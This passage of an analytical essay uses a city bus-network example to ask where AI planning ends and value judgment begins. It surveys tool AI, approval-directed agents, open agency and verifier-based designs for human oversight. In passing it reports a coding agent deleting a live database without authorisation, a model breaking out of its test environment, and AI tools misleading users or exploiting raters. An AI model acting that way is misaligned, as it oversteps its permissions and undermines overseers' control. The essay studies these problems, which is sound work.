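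Decision theory gives the division a mathematical form. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the maximising conception, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(action) = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of P(outcome, given the action) × u(outcome)

The probabilities P are factual premises, and the utilities u are value premises, which express how good each outcome is. If people could write down u in full, they could give it to a machine, which would estimate the probabilities and search for the best action. Human-centred autonomy would then have an exact boundary, because people would supply u and the machine would do everything else.

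The council has no such function to hand over. It has a sentence about quicker journeys to jobs and the hospital.

Aristotle's own text may not support the simple picture either. His Greek phrase means roughly "the things toward the end", and translators disagree about it. The version quoted above has "means", while the one in *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance* has "how to achieve ends". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, pointed out that the phrase can cover both instruments and constituents. An instrument causes a separate result, as a bus lane makes journeys quicker. A constituent counts in itself as part of the end, as an evening bus to the hillside estate is part of a decent bus service. A planner that decides whether to include the evening bus is therefore deciding what the end is.

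### Goals that need filling in

Nobody can plan for "quicker journeys to jobs" without knowing which jobs the council means, at what hours, and whether it cares about the average journey or the slowest ones. Wiggins thought that practical reasoning usually starts with a vague aim like this. Someone wants an interesting holiday, and most of the reasoning goes into working out what would count as one. He argued that Aristotle, too, treated specifying the end as an intellectual problem that calls for practical wisdom. Aurel Kolnai had argued earlier, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), that each possible means usually serves some of a person's ends and damages others, so choosing between means involves weighing the ends.

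Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treated specification as a kind of reasoning distinct from applying a rule by deduction and from finding means to an end. Suppose the council's goal becomes "quicker journeys to jobs, including shifts that finish after eight in the evening". The new goal states more fully what the council wants, but it does not follow logically from the old goal and is not a means to it. To keep such additions from being arbitrary, Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposed specifying an end so that it fits best with all of one's other ends. If the council also wants people without cars to be able to keep their jobs, including the late shifts fits better than leaving them out.

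A planner with a vague goal has to make it specific or stop and ask. If the software takes "jobs" to mean office jobs because most ticket records fall in office hours, it has made an evaluative decision that councillors may not notice. This case fits poorly with the distinction Li and colleagues draw between clarifying an intention, which a machine may do, and revising a goal, which requires the principal's authority. If the council has never thought about night shifts, it has no intention about them to clarify, and including them does not overturn anything it decided.

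People in organisations fill many of these gaps without noticing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that subordinates learn a manager's broader reasons through professional training, tacit knowledge of the organisation and ordinary conversation, and that none of these channels works reliably with an AI agent. The paper therefore proposes that people state their plans, values and commitments explicitly before the agent starts. It calls these distal reasons, and calls the reasons that bear on a single action proximal. A self-driving car can respond correctly to every reason to brake, merge or give way and still fail a passenger who planned to arrive safely rather than quickly. Likewise, a bus planner could get every connection right and still not serve the council's purpose in wanting those connections.

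### Goals that change once people see the cost

Stating the reasons beforehand works only as far as people already know them. John Dewey, in *Theory of Valuation* (1939), argued that people cannot judge an end apart from what it takes to reach it. He used Charles Lamb's comic tale of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Wanting roast pork is reasonable, but burning down a house to get it is absurd, and someone who valued the end in isolation could not object to the burning.

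When the proposal arrives, the council learns that quicker journeys would mean the estate losing its evening buses. It may then decide that it wants somewhat slower journeys. The councillors were not careless when they set the original goal, because nobody could have told them about this trade-off before a person or an AI system had drawn up a plan.

Evaluation cannot be finished before planning begins, because the planner produces some of the information people need to find out what they want. A defender of the simple picture can say that the council's values never changed, since it cared about both speed and the estate from the start and only learned from the plan how the two conflict. Decision theory can describe the case this way, with a fixed function u covering every possible outcome. But nobody could have written u down in advance, so a designer could not have programmed it.

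*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes oversight as a cycle. People set an agenda, the agent acts within it, and people inspect the results and refine the agenda for the next round. Mistakes are easy to correct when a round produces only a draft. But if a round is a year of running buses, a night nurse who can no longer get to work may lose her job before the council refines the agenda.

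### How a shortlist settles the question

Aristotle observed that when people can reach an end in several ways, they consider which is easiest and best. Judging which is best requires a standard, so any search with more than one solution uses a standard to choose among them. The bus network shows how much the choice can depend on that standard.

Suppose the software drafts 5,000 bus networks that all use the same number of bus-hours, and shows the council three. Running buses more often on fewer routes shortens waits, while adding routes puts more people within reach of a stop.

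| Network | Average wait | Residents within walking distance of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 minutes | 70% |
| B | 9 minutes | 85% |
| C | 14 minutes | 95% |

To rank them, someone has to decide how much waiting is worth accepting to bring more residents within reach. Let w be the number of minutes of average wait that the city would accept to bring one more per cent of its residents within walking distance. Each network then gets a penalty, and the lowest penalty wins:

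penalty = average wait + w × percentage of residents beyond walking distance

The penalties are 6 + 30w for A, 9 + 15w for B and 14 + 5w for C.

| w | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | 15.0 | 13.5 | 15.5 | B, A, C |
| 0.6 | 24.0 | 18.0 | 17.0 | C, B, A |

A and B tie when w is 0.2, and B and C tie when it is 0.5, so A is best below 0.2, B between 0.2 and 0.5, and C above 0.5. Moving w from 0.1 to 0.6 changes the ranking from A, B, C to C, B, A, although the facts about the buses stay the same.

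If the city has 50,000 bus journeys a day, choosing B over A adds 2,500 hours of waiting every day. If it has 120,000 residents, the same choice brings 18,000 more of them within reach of a stop. The council can use the ticket records to improve both estimates, but not to determine whether the extra coverage is worth the extra waiting.

Now consider how 5,000 networks became three. If the planner ranked them all with w at 0.1, it might return three networks with waits of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.2 minutes that each reach about 70% of residents. The council is then free to choose, but only between near-copies of A whose waits differ by less than twenty seconds. By this stage the planner has already fixed the weight. (Control over the options is a familiar source of power in organisations.)

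A more careful planner could discard only those networks that another network beats on both measures. This step needs no weight, but it needs a complete list of measures. Suppose network D has an average wait of 9.5 minutes, reaches 84% of residents, and runs an evening bus on every route. B beats it on both measures, so the planner discards D, although a council that cared about evenings might well prefer it. Neither measure covers evening service, so the estate, which has a stop under B, counts as within walking distance even if the last bus leaves at eight.

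Ranking by weighted scores can hide options too. Network E has an average wait of 12 minutes and reaches 90% of residents, which puts it between B and C on both measures. Its penalty, 12 + 10w, is lower than B's only if w is above 0.6 and lower than C's only if w is below 0.4, so E never comes first. A council looking for a compromise might still choose E, but it will never see E if the planner keeps only the winner at each weight.

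A planner also needs a standard for deciding when to stop searching. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who seem perfectly rational often settle for an option that is good enough when they know a better one is available. A planner that does this needs a criterion for what is good enough and for whom.

The same thing happens in more routine work than redesigning a bus network. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour and declining low-priority requests. Each time it turns down a journalist and lets a student through, it judges whose request matters. The leader could check every refusal, but then the agent would save her little work.

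### Subgoals as ends

Simon described organisations as hierarchies in which one level's means are the ends of the level below. The council wants quicker journeys. The planner decides that shorter turnarounds at the terminus would help, and gives that task to a second program, which scores every timetable by its turnaround time. The second program may cut the few minutes in which a bus waits for a late train, because waiting lengthens the turnaround. The new timetable scores better, but passengers who miss the bus have a longer journey, which the council was trying to prevent.

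AI agents can now build several such levels by themselves, by recruiting other AI systems as assistants. Li and colleagues cite a study of 1,642 records from such multi-agent systems, which sorted the failures into poor system design, misalignment between agents, and flawed checking of the finished task. They recommend bringing in outside information where one agent hands work to another, and checking the system as a whole, because components that each work as designed can still fail together.

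Whether something counts as planning or evaluation therefore depends partly on the level in the hierarchy. For the council, setting the turnaround target is a detail of the plan, but for the program below, the target is the standard of success. The principle can reserve for people the judgments that apply the principal's standard, but not every judgment in the hierarchy.

### Four places to draw the line

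Designers still need to know when the software should proceed on its own and when it should consult people. They could draw the line between goals and solutions, between reversible and irreversible acts, or between settled and contested aims. They could also require the planner to consult people whenever its choice depends on how much weight a value gets. The table applies each test to four decisions from the bus project and shows who would decide.

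| Decision | Goal or solution | Reversible or irreversible | Settled or contested | Depends on a value weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim at school attendance instead of jobs | Council | Planner | Council | Council |
| End the estate's evening service | Planner | Planner | Council, once the estate objects | Council |
| Sell a depot the new network does not need | Planner | Council | Planner, unless someone objects | Council |
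| Print the new timetables | Planner | Council | Planner | Planner |

The distinction between goals and solutions comes closest to the old one between ends and means. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) separate goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the AI. Solution autonomy lets the system determine how to reach the goal and change its approach as it learns more. They point out that this freedom also makes its actions hard to predict.

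This line can leave most of what people object to inside the solution. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the data-protection regulator rejected that defence. Catching fraud was a legitimate goal, but the method was discriminatory. Reed and colleagues also warn that an agent may tolerate particular risks far more or less than its user does, and that the difference is hard to detect. This line leaves the machine to decide how much risk to accept, which is a value judgment.

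European data-protection law uses similar words but draws the line elsewhere. The organisation in control of personal data is the one that decides the "purposes and means" of processing it. Reed and colleagues read this to mean that an organisation that lets an agent determine those things has made a decision about them. On that reading, the organisation is responsible for both the goal and the solution, but a designer can't use it to decide when the agent should stop and ask.

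Reversibility is easier to apply. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a proposed design for organisations that use AI agents, has people supervise routine acts and refers every irreversible act to a human. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats reversibility as one factor among several and would relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. One reason to want such a rule is an incident Li and colleagues mention, in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database without authorisation while code changes were forbidden.

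But reversibility measures how hard a mistake would be to repair, not whether a choice involves values. The council can restore the estate's evening bus with one vote, so under this test the planner may remove it. Printing a timetable can't be undone, so the council has to decide on it, even though there is nothing to evaluate. Small reversible steps can also add up to a permanent change. If the planner drops one stop a month, the council could restore any of them, but after three years the people who used them may have bought cars or moved.

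Li and colleagues grade tasks partly by how far people dispute the goal. Where the dispute is substantial, they would leave the decision with the principal. A coding task with agreed requirements gets a low grade. But the grade may change as planning proceeds. Everyone in the city favours quicker journeys until the estate's residents learn what they would lose. An aim can also look settled because the people who would object don't know about it yet. Li and colleagues describe their grades as qualitative judgments about a stated stage of a task, so the city could grade the project again when a draft appears. This would help if the graders had heard from the people who stand to lose.

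The value-weight test checks whether the best option changes within the range of weights that the principal might hold. If the council has made clear that w is between 0.25 and 0.45, network B is best throughout that range and the planner can proceed. If the council has only indicated something between 0.1 and 0.3, the best option changes at 0.2 and the planner should ask. Of the tests in the table, only this one refers the evening service to the council before the estate has objected. It also leaves the printing to the planner and refers to the council the sale of the depot, which trades money now against room to expand later.

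Applied strictly, the test would stop all work, because almost every choice depends on some weight. Moving a stop fifty metres shortens one household's walk and lengthens another's. A planner can deal with this by calculating how much worse its choice would be if the weight were wrong. If it chooses A on the assumption that w is 0.1, but the council's real weight is 0.3, the penalty is 15, when B's would have been 13.5. That difference is equivalent to 1.5 extra minutes of waiting on the average journey. If the real weight is 0.6, the difference is equivalent to 7 extra minutes. The council could tell the planner to ask only when the possible loss exceeds one minute. Setting that threshold is another value judgment, but the council has to make it only once.

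This test seems the best of the four, but it covers only the values that the planner has been told about or has recognised. For example, a planner that never considered people's evenings won't report a trade-off that affects them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes that people decide in advance when an agent should consult them, using conditions that include tripwires and uncertainty thresholds. Someone or something still has to recognise when a condition applies, and in some proposed uses that would be the agent itself.

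### Choosing military targets

In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) examines one such case, in which agents built on large language models combine drone footage, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture for commanders. The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a military target to striking it. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents, but a United States defence strategy from January 2026 explicitly includes plans for agents in battle management and the kill chain.

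On paper, this arrangement fits human-centred autonomy, since the machine assembles the picture and a person decides whether to strike. Davidovic argues that the person's judgment may nevertheless count for very little:

1. Human judgment does its job only if it forms part of the explanation of why an outcome occurred.
2. The explanation of why one target was struck and not another lies largely in how someone selected and interpreted the data.
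3. The agents do this selecting and interpreting. They decide which sensors to use, which of two conflicting reports to believe, how much confidence is enough, and when to consult a human.
4. A person who approves the strike at the end is therefore not exercising the judgment that matters most.

She compares the commander to a prosecutor who receives evidence from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent person, but this happens mainly because the officer left out the video.

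In another of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, which matches the hostage's clothing, and names a probable truck. The probability needed to justify stopping it depends on how much harm stopping the wrong truck would do and how much good stopping the right one would do. If the harm is nine times the good, the probability must be above 0.9. If they are equal, it must be above 0.5. A confidence threshold therefore contains a value weight, even though it looks like a technical setting, and an agent that lowers its threshold because of its experience with similar trucks has changed that weight.

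Davidovic argues that it isn't enough for people to exercise their judgment earlier, when they design and test the agent. The agent sets new subgoals and changes its plans as circumstances change, so the original intentions of developers and commanders may no longer explain what it does. She also finds live supervision inadequate, because the agent processes too much for a person to follow. The supervisor would need another AI system, which would also have to interpret the information it received.

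The prosecutor comparison depends on the prosecutor not knowing about the alibi. A prosecutor who can demand the whole file, and who always asks where the suspect was at the time, is much better placed. Commanders have also long relied on staff to filter information, and few people conclude that a commander's judgment is therefore empty. In Davidovic's case, however, a machine does the filtering, so if the commander's judgment adds little, no other human judgment makes up for it. Her argument is strong when a person only approves the strike, but weaker when people set the confidence thresholds and can inspect the evidence that the agent discarded, although in battle they may have no time to inspect it.

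Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents would be unrealistic. She recommends better testing, limits on how far removed human judgment can be from the outcome, and control software with some parts that no language model interprets. The last measure affects when the system consults a human because, as she points out, a language model may decide whether a rule for doing so applies, even when programmers have written the rule explicitly.

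### Professional urban planning

City planning is a less lethal test case, and some measurements are available. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 405 scenarios based on professional examinations and university courses in the United States and China. The scenarios covered four areas of planning knowledge and five levels of thinking, adapted from a well-known classification of educational goals. An AI judge scored answers at the three lower levels, and a panel of five experts assessed those at the top two.

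| Level | What the questions asked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Pick the one correct statement | 89.6% |
| Understand | Pick all the correct statements | 55.3% |
| Apply | Use knowledge to solve a planning problem | 76.2% |
| Analyze | Decide whether a claim about planning is valid | 81.8% |
| Evaluate | Supply the technical term for a situation | 37.9% |

The models' good results on analysis and poor results on evaluation are only weak support for human-centred autonomy, because the "Evaluate" questions did not test evaluation as defined here. One described a city with several loosely connected centres, and the correct answer was "multiple nuclei model". A model can produce that term without being able to judge whether the estate should keep its bus. The scores are also hard to compare because the format of the questions changed from level to level, and accepting or rejecting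 a single claim is easier than finding every correct statement in a list.

The averages also come mostly from small models, some with only about half a billion parameters, and the three commercial models were the cheaper versions in their families. On the American scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7% at the "Evaluate" level and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 71.6%. Deng and colleagues believe that professional judgment in planning is hard to automate for structural reasons, but low scores from small models on a vocabulary test are weak evidence for this.

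Their observations about how the models answered are more useful. In one scenario, a request for a zoning exception set preserving a neighbourhood against affordable housing. The models typically listed all the relevant considerations and concluded that the decision should balance everyone's interests. Deng and colleagues call this "wickedness paralysis" and count it as a failure, because a professional planner has to take a position. The name comes from "wicked problems", a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used in 1973 for planning problems that have no definitive formulation and whose solutions can only be judged better or worse, according to contested values.

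Under human-centred autonomy, the software should leave that position to the council, but telling the council to balance its interests is still poor help. A better answer would identify the value that decides the matter and show what follows from each view of it. For the buses, the software could report that A is best if the council would accept less than 0.2 minutes of extra waiting for each additional per cent of residents served, and that B is best if it would accept somewhat more. Designers would learn more from a benchmark that rewarded this kind of answer than from one that penalises every refusal to choose.

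Deng and colleagues also sort planning work by how safely a city can delegate it. In their scheme, AI can do tasks such as literature reviews and scenario generation with standard professional review, while people keep normative judgment. The bus networks show why this division is too simple. Generating scenarios includes deciding which ones to leave out, so a city that delegates this task may also be delegating some normative judgment. Factual errors can also exclude scenarios. The models sometimes invented planning regulations, and an AI planner that applied an invented rule about the distance between stops would exclude every network that broke it.

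### Working with a blurred line

The distinction can still be useful without a sharp boundary. Nobody can name the minute when day turns into night, yet traffic laws specify when drivers must switch on their headlights. Working out whether a long bus can turn into a narrow street is clearly planning, while changing the aim from access to jobs to school attendance is clearly evaluation. For the cases in between, a city can adopt a rule, such as a list of decisions reserved for the council, and change it if it works badly.

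The comparison with dusk is imperfect, though, because inattention can move the line between planning and evaluation without anyone deciding to move it, but it can't make night come earlier. Whenever the planner fills a gap in its instructions and nobody objects, its choice may become a precedent for the next plan. Davidovic describes agents that use their memory of past decisions to interpret new instructions. In a few years, the council could find that "jobs" has come to mean office jobs, although no one proposed this.

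A fixed rule about who decides what will not prevent such drift unless people can also see how the plans they receive were chosen. The council could require the planner to return the best network for each of several weights and to list the measures it used. It could also ask for the discarded networks in a form that people can sort by other measures. A councillor who sorted them by the time of the last bus would find network D, which has evening service on every route. She could do this without settling where planning ends, but she would have to think to check the last bus, which is more likely if someone from the estate is in the room.

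## Designs that separate the planner from the evaluator

Whether a council can look through the bus networks a planner discarded depends on how engineers built the planner. A program that weighs the options, draws the network and publishes the timetables in a single process may leave people no alternatives to inspect and no chance to object. Several researchers have therefore proposed separating these functions so that people can step in between them.

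### Taking an agent apart

An agent in the ordinary sense has goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. Someone who wants a cup of tea knows where the kettle is, works out that she must go downstairs to switch it on, and is physically able to do so. A person has all four, but they can also be divided among different parties. In the bus project, the council sets the goal, most of the understanding of the situation comes from the ticket records and street map, the software plans, and drivers and road crews carry out the plan.

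People already split agency in several ways. A career coach supplies only planning, because the client describes the situation and carries out the plan. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes treatment for the patient to follow at home also supplies knowledge of the situation. A web designer working to a brief builds the site and does the planning needed to build it, while the client keeps the wider reasons for wanting a website. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals.

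Once planning is a separate component, it is a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns an action:

action = plan(situation, goal)

If the council changes the goal from jobs to school attendance, the same function returns a different network. A navigation app is this kind of function for driving. It doesn't need to want its user to arrive, or to keep one user's destination as a goal when the next user asks for directions.

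It is an open question whether a planner much more capable than a navigation app can also lack motives. People can plan for goals they don't have, as a homeowner does when she works out how a burglar would get in. But she still has goals of her own, and engineers who train a powerful general planner may accidentally give it some too. A developer might also build in a motive deliberately. A bias is less worrying than a motive. A friend who never suggests anything illegal gives biased advice but isn't using it to pursue a goal, whereas a bus-planning AI with a motive might favour networks that give it more control over the city's systems.

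The four features do not include a separate place for evaluation. To judge a plan, an evaluator needs to know the goal and something about the situation that did not come from the planner, as with the hospital clinic that moved.

### Tool AI

The simplest way to separate the functions is to have the machine plan but not act. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critical review of a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another.

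Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs that both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well on P. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which second step to install. Karnofsky argued that a tool built this way has no reason to mislead anyone, because its instructions don't make it try to bring A about. If it needs more data, it can recommend how to collect them.

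The bus planner is a tool in this sense, but someone still has to choose P, including how much weight it gives to coverage. The planner therefore still does the first round of evaluation, even though it cannot act. Users can correct that evaluation only if they can see and change the weight.

The report to the user is another weak point. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, relays Stuart Armstrong's observation that a summary may omit the drawback people would care about most, or describe it as favourably as possible. Users also tend to stop checking as they come to trust the tool.

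A tool might even recommend that its owners turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan makes good use of all its owner's resources, including the AI itself. The best bus plan might be to let the software redirect buses minute by minute. The council could refuse, but it would be rejecting the option with the highest score.

### Acting on predicted approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested in 2014 that a machine could act safely if it chose its actions by how a person would rate them. His proposal, which the reference site Arbital carries as *Approval directed agents*, concerns a machine called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating:

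choose the action a that maximises E[Hugh's rating of a after long consideration]

A goal-directed agent would instead maximise the expected value of the consequences. In chess, it would play whichever move was most likely to win, even if Hugh could never understand it. Arthur plays a move only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever of them is weaker limits the quality of the decision. But Arthur has no reason to resist being switched off if Hugh would rate resistance badly.

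This arrangement saves Hugh a great deal of work because Arthur predicts how he would rate the actions instead of having him rate them. An approval-directed bus planner that foresaw the committee's objection to cutting the estate's evening service would keep the service without consulting the committee. But if the planner wrongly predicted that the committee would accept the cut, it would also withdraw the service without consulting anyone.

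Arthur might also have to pursue goals internally in order to predict Hugh well. Christiano's answer was to apply the same rule inside the machine, so that Arthur performs a calculation only because Hugh would rate that step highly. This extends the method to Arthur's reasoning, but it requires predictions of Hugh's opinion about thousands of calculations he has never thought about. (A machine that selects for high ratings may also learn to exploit the rater.)

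### From AI services to open agencies

Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of many services for particular tasks, without any single agent pursuing goals across all of them. A city could get its demand forecasts from one service, its routes from another and its timetables from a third.

In his open agency model of 2023, Drexler described how such components could work together on a large project:

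1. People give a goal and a budget to several generative models, which produce many different plans.
2. Other AI systems compare and criticise the plans.
3. People choose among them with the help of those criticisms.
4. Agents with limited tasks, budgets and schedules carry out the chosen plan in small increments.
5. Separate systems monitor the results, and people revise the plan.

*Role Architectures*, Drexler's follow-up essay from the same year, says of the third step that "choice is a human function, supported by AI-enabled evaluation and explanation". The open agency is the closest of these designs to human-centred autonomy. The small increments also limit the damage when a component makes a mistake. If the city switches one depot to the new network before the others, a faulty forecast affects one part of the city for a few weeks, and the committee can still change the rest of the plan.

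The open agency model suits projects that combine several skills over a long period, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be better for driving a car, where decisions must be made too quickly to pass between proposers and critics.

Producing many plans doesn't solve the shortlist problem, because the critics influence which plans make the shortlist. To solve it, the critics would have to measure different things, and someone who knows about the evening buses would have to help choose what they measure.

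### Specifications and proofs

David Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, wanted something closer to a proof than a critic's opinion, which may be wrong. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), he proposed separating three activities: describing the world and what people want from it, using that description to plan, and acting in real time.

In Dalrymple's design, AI systems would first help people write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. Others, which he called elicitors, would help people express their wishes in the language of that model. A separate system would then search for policies (rules for what to do in each situation), and a verifier would test them against the model. A program he called a bargaining solver would calculate how good each policy was for each stakeholder and select one as a compromise. Finally, the stakeholders would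 decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to use it.

Some elicitors would search for plans that satisfy every wish written down so far but that people would still hate. For the buses, such a program would look for something like the hillside estate's timetable and show it to the council before planning began. This is meant to uncover goals that people discover only when they see a plan's drawbacks, though it can reveal only drawbacks that the model of the city represents.

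Dalrymple expected the model to be uncertain, so he proposed using a set of models and requiring a policy to be acceptable under every one. Suppose the council requires that the new network raise the chance of a missed hospital appointment by no more than one percentage point compared with the old one. Three models of passenger demand put the increase at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.6 points. The average is below 0.8, but the network fails because the third model's estimate is above the limit. Even if a network passes under all three models, the guarantee may not hold if none of them resembles the real city.

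Later designs of this kind are called Guaranteed Safe AI. People specify which effects are acceptable, and a verifier uses a model of the world to check whether a plan meets that specification. People don't have to trust the planner, as long as they trust the much simpler verifier. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of a British research effort, explains that the AI would supply a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Similarly, it may take hours to construct a roster that gives every driver enough rest, but only minutes to confirm that it does.

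When machines do both the searching and the checking, people mainly judge the specification and the assumptions behind it, which are hard to read. One objection in the discussion of Dalrymple's proposal was that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long. The reply was that informal judgment is inconsistent too, and that a specification, like laws, needs to cover only the most important harms and a minimum of good outcomes. The reply also cited as a precedent Google's billions of lines of code, each reviewed by at least three people. But a councillor reviewing a formal rule about "adequate service" may not yet have decided what the rule should require, whereas a programmer reviewing a line of code can usually say what it should do.

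### Which designs let machines evaluate

All of these designs have machines doing some of the evaluation.

| Design | Who plans | Who judges | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | The tool | The tool ranks the options, then the user decides | The user |
| Approval-directed agent | The agent | The agent, by predicting a person's rating | The agent |
| Open agency | Several generative models | AI critics advise, then people choose | Agents with limited tasks |
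| Open Agency Architecture | A system that searches for policies | A verifier and a bargaining solver, then stakeholders vote | The approved policy and the systems it delegates to |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Any AI system, trusted or not | A verifier, using a specification that people supplied | The system, once its plan passes |

The principle allows machines to evaluate plans as long as people have authority over the standard and the verdict. Tool AI and the open agency meet this condition if people see enough of the options. An approval-directed agent uses a person's standard, but the person doesn't get to apply it, so this design fits the principle only if someone adds a checkpoint. A verifier fits if people can change the specification after seeing which plans it accepts, because otherwise the council's authority ends when planning starts.

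Dalrymple's bargaining solver needs a closer look because it chooses between people's interests. He did not commit himself to one formula, but a standard rule in game theory, due to John Nash, picks the option with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Take the three bus networks from before, with average waits of 6, 9 and 14 minutes and with 70%, 85% and 95% of residents near a stop. Suppose one group cares only about waits and the other only about coverage. If failure to agree would leave the city with 15-minute waits and 65% coverage, the products are:

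- A: 9 × 5 = 45
- B: 6 × 20 = 120
- C: 1 × 30 = 30

The solver picks B. If failing to agree instead meant an emergency timetable with 30-minute waits, the products would be 120, 420 and 480, and the solver would pick C. The rule doesn't require anyone to weight coverage against waiting, but its answer depends on what happens if there is no agreement. Someone must choose that fallback and the bargaining rule, and both choices are evaluative. Stakeholders can reject the result in the final vote, but they would find it hard to object to the fallback if their report didn't mention it.

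Dalrymple also suggested that the founding coalition might let its highest-level policy run for decades. A city council that voted once and then waited that long would lose most of its authority to judge results, so human-centred autonomy would require reviews in between.

### What became of the programmes

Dalrymple's proposal led to Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its original thesis, from early 2024, had two aims: to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets a plan through only after verification.

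In November 2025, Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* why the programme had dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The application deadline for the next phase had been close, and he thought it more likely than not that no team would have won funding.

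By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to her revised thesis, the programme moved the £18 million reserved for training models into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The thesis also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One proposed demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

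Faster AI progress makes it easier to find plans and proofs, which helps anyone who wants to use a verifier. But a gatekeeper is a safeguard only where somebody requires planners to go through it, and the programme has scaled back its aims for establishing such requirements. Ammann's thesis also includes work on how groups of people should agree on specifications, which better proof-finding will not settle.

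Commercial development has mostly moved away from tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says Drexler has left several questions underexplored, including when people would still want agents.

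### Why agents may outcompete tools

Gwern's essay argues that people will want agents nearly everywhere, for economic reasons and because agents will be more intelligent.

The economic argument is that people cause delay. When one step in a process gets faster, the remaining steps limit the total improvement, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a person accounts for half the time taken by a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Firms that remove the person can go much faster. Gwern sees a similar change in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among moves the computer suggested, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

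The argument about intelligence is that an agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting, so it should do at least as well as the tool when acting is useless, and better when acting helps. Acting also helps machines learn, because a system that can choose which data to study learns more from the same amount of data than one that can't. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and finding positions that its human examples did not contain.

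Speed matters less for a bus network than for trading. If the planner takes a day and the committee takes thirty, removing the committee would cut planning and approval from 31 days to one, but the city might still need months to tell passengers, move stops and retrain drivers. The economic argument for removing human approval is much stronger for decisions that repeat every minute, such as how to respond to delayed buses, which a council would soon give up trying to approve individually.

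As for intelligence, many of Gwern's examples concern actions inside a computer, such as choosing data, running simulations or deciding how long to think. A planner can be free to do all of these without being allowed to move a bus stop. AlphaGo's games against itself changed nothing outside the machine. Karnofsky also allowed a tool a small set of safe actions for gathering data. This reply to Gwern is weaker when a planner can learn only by trying things in the world. Passengers' reactions to a new route are hard to simulate, so a planner that could run small trials might well find better networks. The council could approve the trials one by one or set limits for them in advance, but keeping this control would slow the planner's learning.

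Karnofsky responded to the worry that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power. He thought anyone who would release an untested agent in a race would also ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That may be right about reckless developers, but it doesn't address careful companies that gradually remove approvals because customers find them slow.

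Drexler's design makes separation less expensive but does not eliminate the expense. *Role Architectures* points out that additional AI proposers and critics require computing time instead of salaries, and that one general model can often fill several roles with different instructions. An agency could therefore have a hundred AI critics review a plan cheaply before it reaches the committee, but the committee would remain the slow part unless the critics made its work easier.

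### Whether one component contains the whole problem

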